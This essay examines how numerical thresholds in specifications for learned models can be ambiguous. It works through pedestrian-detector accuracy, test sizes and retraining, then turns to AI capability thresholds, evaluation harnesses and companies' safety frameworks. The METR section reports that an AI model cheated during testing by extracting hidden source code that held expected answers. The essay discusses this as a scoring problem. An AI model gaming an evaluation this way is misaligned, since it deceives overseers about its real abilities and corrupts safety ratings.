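All these alternatives still require a decision. A surgical robot must either carry out an instruction or ask about it, and a team with a deadline must stop reviewing at some point. Without a stated cut-off, each reviewer will apply their own, which may change when they are tired or when a sentence is inconvenient to rewrite. In the study by Massey and colleagues, students' agreement on which paragraphs were ambiguous was little better than chance, so individual judgment isn't obviously more accurate than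 a stated cut-off.

A fixed cut-off also lets other people check the decision. They can ask why a sentence passed, apply the same rule to another document and notice if someone relaxed it to meet a deadline. This works only if the team records how the score was produced, including the panel size, the detector and its settings, and keeps the raw score next to the label.

The team also needs its own labelled sentences to test the cut-off whenever the detector changes. Even a small set can reveal a serious problem. If recall fell from 90% to 70% on a set with 50 ambiguous sentences, the detector would correctly flag about 35 of them instead of 45.

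## Numerical thresholds in specifications for learned models

Specifications for learned models often contain cut-offs of their own, such as "The model shall detect pedestrians with 95% accuracy." The number makes the requirement look exact, but anyone who wants to test it has to answer several questions first:

- Is accuracy the share of pedestrians that the model detects, the share of its detections that are real, or the share of images it gets right?
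- Which pedestrians count? They could be anyone in view, or only people near the road and within a certain distance.
- Does the 95% have to hold for children and in fog, or only on average?
- Does the model get one image of each pedestrian or several, and from which camera?
- Is 95% the result on the test, or the true rate that the test has to demonstrate?
- Does a pass still count after the developer retrains the model?

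Most of these gaps are underspecification, although "accuracy" also has several distinct readings.

### One model, several verdicts

Suppose a test uses 2,000 images, of which 400 show one pedestrian each (320 adults and 80 children). The model detects 312 of the adults and 60 of the children. It also falsely detects a pedestrian in 16 of the 1,600 images without pedestrians.

| Reading of "95% accuracy" | Calculation | Result | Verdict |
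|---|---|---|---|
| Images classified correctly | 1,956 / 2,000 | 97.8% | Pass |
| Detections that are real | 372 / 388 | 95.9% | Pass |
| Pedestrians detected | 372 / 400 | 93.0% | Fail |
| Adults detected | 312 / 320 | 97.5% | Pass |
| Children detected | 60 / 80 | 75.0% | Fail |

The top figure is high partly because most of the images are empty.

Whether the model passes also depends on the mix of pedestrians. If 10% of them had been children, the same model would have detected 95.3% of all pedestrians and passed. Outside a school, where half might be children, it would detect 86%.

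*From Failure to Alignment* (2026), which proposes a requirements-engineering method for machine-learned systems, tested a pedestrian detector by changing one condition at a time. The detector failed systematically for children and did worse in fog. The paper counts these failures as violations of the requirement because the assumptions about where the system will operate include both conditions. A supplier who had assumed adults in clear weather could call the same failures out of scope.

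A car can also combine detections from several images before it reacts. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) separates a model's performance on individual images from that of the component around it, which confirms a sign only after enough detections. Suppose the car brakes when the model detects a pedestrian in at least two of three consecutive images. If misses in successive images are independent, the component detects 99.8% of adults and 84.4% of children, or 96.7% of pedestrians in the original mix, and passes. In practice, the misses are unlikely to be independent, because a child the model misses in one image looks much the same in the next.

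*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency-braking system, answers some of these questions in its requirements, which cover only pedestrians on or close to the road and apply when the radar has detected an object less than four seconds from collision. The system must identify pedestrians with 93% accuracy within 80 metres, miss no more than 7% within 50 metres, and keep false positives per image to 0.1% within 80 metres.

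The separate limits on misses and false alarms are an improvement, but the word "accuracy" is still ambiguous. If it means the share of pedestrians detected, 93% accuracy and a 7% miss rate are the same limit applied over different distances. If it also counts images without pedestrians, the two limits measure different things. The false-alarm limit is also less strict than it looks, because at the required minimum of 10 images a second, it allows about one false alarm every 100 seconds while the radar is tracking such an object.

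The 93% comes from an example in AMLAS, a guide to safety assurance for machine learning, and SMIRK's developers then checked it in their own tests. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* instead derives the requirements for the component and model from the needs of the whole system, which can change the number considerably. With the two-out-of-three rule and independent misses, a model needs to detect only about 86.5% of pedestrians in single images for the component to detect 95%.

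### How large the test must be

If a model's true detection rate is 95%, the chance that it detects *n* randomly chosen pedestrians in a row is 0.95ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 95%, a test with no misses therefore needs

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 59.

A test that allows one miss needs at least 93 pedestrians, and one that allows two needs at least 124. With 400 pedestrians, the model may miss at most 12, so it has to detect at least 97% of them. A model that detects 381 out of 400 (95.3%) passes if the requirement refers to the test result and fails if it refers to a rate that the test must demonstrate.

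A supplier could also try to put the burden of proof on the customer. For the model that detected 372 out of 400, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 90% to just over 95%, so the supplier could say that the test hasn't proved a shortfall.

A model that meets a threshold can still fail a small test. If a model's true detection rate is 97%, the test needs about 630 pedestrians to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is at least 95%. The fog experiment in *From Failure to Alignment* used five runs for each type of pedestrian. Five runs can reveal a systematic failure, but even five detections out of five would show only that the true rate is above 55%.

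Retraining creates a new model, and the old test result provides little evidence about how it performs. Suppose the new version detects 98.5% of adults but only 70% of children. If 10% of pedestrians are children, the overall detection rate rises from 95.3% to 95.7%, so the new version passes by a wider margin despite being worse at detecting children. Repeated retraining also gives a developer more chances to pass by luck, as repeated rewording does for a writer. If ten versions all have a true detection rate of 93% and each is tested on a new sample of 400 pedestrians, there is about an even chance that at least one version detects at least 95% of its sample.

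### Thresholds on current AI models

The same problems affect ratings of general-purpose AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates them, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that the model completes half the time. During its tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In June, METR (2026) published three estimates:

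| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Suppose a policy requires extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below that limit under METR's standard rule but above it under the alternatives. Even under the standard rule, the interval around its estimate includes 24 hours.

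Counting cheating as failure can understate the ability of a model that could have done the task honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three resulting figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

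The tasks can also change. In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A 24-hour limit written for the old tasks would now refer to a different set of tasks.

Test conditions made an even clearer difference for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

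| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra would clear an 80% threshold at every reasoning setting with the Provider Adapter and at none with the Standard harness. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same conditions, and the adapter to show what a model can do with features its provider designed for it. A buyer comparing models might want the Standard score, but a regulator worried about misuse would probably want the higher adapter score, since a user could have access to those features.

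Readers can easily lose track of which conditions produced a score. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the lower score came from the Standard harness.

Sometimes the models are scored on different tasks. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark of professional work. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine tasks that used a fallback model. Fable's score on the full set could fall anywhere in a 7.4-point range, depending on how it would have done on those nine tasks, and that range is wider than the reported lead.

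### A capability level as specification text

Some thresholds for AI models are defined mostly in words. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High and Critical levels for dangerous capabilities. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

One way to reach Critical in cybersecurity is to produce, "without human intervention", working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is an attack that uses a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about. The other way is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. Several of the quoted terms could decide a rating:

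| Term | What a rater has to decide |
|---|---|
| Many | Whether three systems are enough, or thirty, and whether two versions of one product count twice |
| Hardened | Whether an up-to-date browser with its normal settings qualifies |
| Critical | Whether this means any widely used software, or only systems such as power grids |
| All severity levels | Whether the model needs exploits at every level, or only has to manage the most severe |
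| Without human intervention | Whether a person may choose the target or restart a stalled run |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra had reached Critical. Astra had built a chain of exploits that took over a computer when its browser opened a file, and had found flaws in a hardened operating system that gave an ordinary user full control. These findings are strong evidence of skill, but it is a matter of judgment whether a browser and an operating system count as "many" critical systems.

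The announcement quotes the original definition but also paraphrases it loosely enough that a model could meet the paraphrase without meeting the definition. The paraphrase refers to "many well-protected systems", omitting "critical", and to work without a person guiding each step, which would allow occasional help.

OpenAI interprets these terms itself. It sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance, but a score above a threshold doesn't settle the rating. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and also uses "holistic judgment" of all the evidence to decide. The group sends its recommendations to the company's leadership, and a board committee provides oversight.

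Outside evaluators don't necessarily check the rating. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it collected evidence about the model's research abilities but did not try to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

A capability threshold that includes a number still requires judgment. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes one such threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company reaches it when it observes or expects capability progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI, not to extra computing power or other inputs.

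According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in August that its models had not reached this threshold. In early November it told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own view, concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had already crossed it.

Those findings are consistent with both positions. METR's best guess was that the rate of progress had doubled, but it thought the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. The estimate from benchmark scores alone was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The baseline was progress before October 2025, when AI may already have been helping.

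The rating could also depend on how "attributable" is read. Rodriguez reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If progress has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old rate. The threshold would be met if AI only has to be the main cause of the doubling, but not if it has to account for all of it.

### Applying a level when in doubt

Defenders of broadly worded levels can reply that a developer can act without an exact measurement. On 7 August, more than three weeks before it rated Astra Critical, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's agentic uses for risky actions. A rule based only on a fixed test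 score might have delayed these steps until the score was available, or never triggered them if Astra had scored just below the threshold.

This is a good argument for leaving some room for judgment. But the wording works as a precaution only if the developer applies the higher level when in doubt. Anthropic did not do this in its August rating. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) later found it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

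The contrast shows why a specification should state who has the burden of proof, as a pedestrian test should. It doesn't show that one company was more careful overall, because the two were applying different thresholds to different risks. OpenAI's framework partly does this by requiring extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical, but it doesn't state how likely that has to be.

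### Why ambiguity detectors miss these gaps

"The model shall detect pedestrians with 95% accuracy" has only one sensible parse. A parse ranker might still flag it as ambiguous, because "with 95% accuracy" could grammatically describe the pedestrians. Choosing the right parse would not settle whether empty images count toward the accuracy figure.

Comparing meanings doesn't help much either, because two engineers can agree on what the sentence means in ordinary English and still disagree about how to measure accuracy. A meaning graph would contain the same "accuracy" node whichever formula the requirement's writer meant. An entailment test could check whether the requirement implies that the model detects 95% of children, but someone would have to think of that question first.

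Several engineers or models could expose some of the gaps by each writing a test script from the requirement and running it on the same stored results. On the 2,000 images, one script might print 97.8% and another 93.0%, and the author would have to choose between them. This applies ClarifyGPT's method to the test instead of the product. It would miss any choice that all the writers made the same way, and it couldn't reveal that the stored images contained no fog.

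### Test procedures and borderline cases

The most direct remedy is to write the test into the requirement. For the pedestrian detector, that might look like this:

> Each released version shall detect at least 95% of pedestrians who are on or beside the road and within 50 metres. A detection requires a correct result in two of three consecutive images. The developer shall demonstrate this rate with 95% confidence separately for adults and children, in clear weather and in fog, on recordings not used in training or earlier tests.

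It would still need a limit on false alarms and definitions of "child" and "fog", but it would leave the tester far fewer choices. Writing the procedure also shows how large the test must be. With four groups, the smallest possible test has 236 pedestrians and allows no misses. If the true rate is 97% in every group and each group has 630 pedestrians, the model has an 80% chance of passing in each group but only a 41% chance of passing in all four. Raising the chance of passing in all four to 80% would take about 1,000 pedestrians per group, or 4,000 in total. A customer who can't test that many may have to accept less confidence or fewer groups, but will know what the test leaves out.

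Worked examples of borderline cases can clarify terms that are hard to quantify. For example, OpenAI could state whether a model that breaks into three browsers but no industrial control system has reached Critical, and whether a model acts "without human intervention" if a person only restarts a crashed tool. If the Safety Advisory Group rated such cases before seeing a new model's results, its members would learn whether they interpret "many" and "without human intervention" the same way. Outsiders could then compare later ratings with the examples.

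A fixed procedure can go out of date. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits from known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the material in training (contamination), so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. A specification that named only ExploitBench would have kept a test that no longer measured much. The procedure should include a rule for replacing tests, such as running the old and new tests on the same models before moving a threshold from one to the other.

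There may soon be a chance to settle these details in advance. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

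Perplexity per token is hard to compare across models because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same passage the same total probability, e⁻²⁰⁰. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens, its perplexity is e², or 7.4. If the other divides it into 125, its perplexity is e¹·⁶, or 5.0, although it predicted the passage no better. Measuring per character would remove this difference. A change of harness raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score from 62.7% to 99.9% but would not change its perplexity on a fixed text, so a threshold based on perplexity alone would not reflect the higher score.
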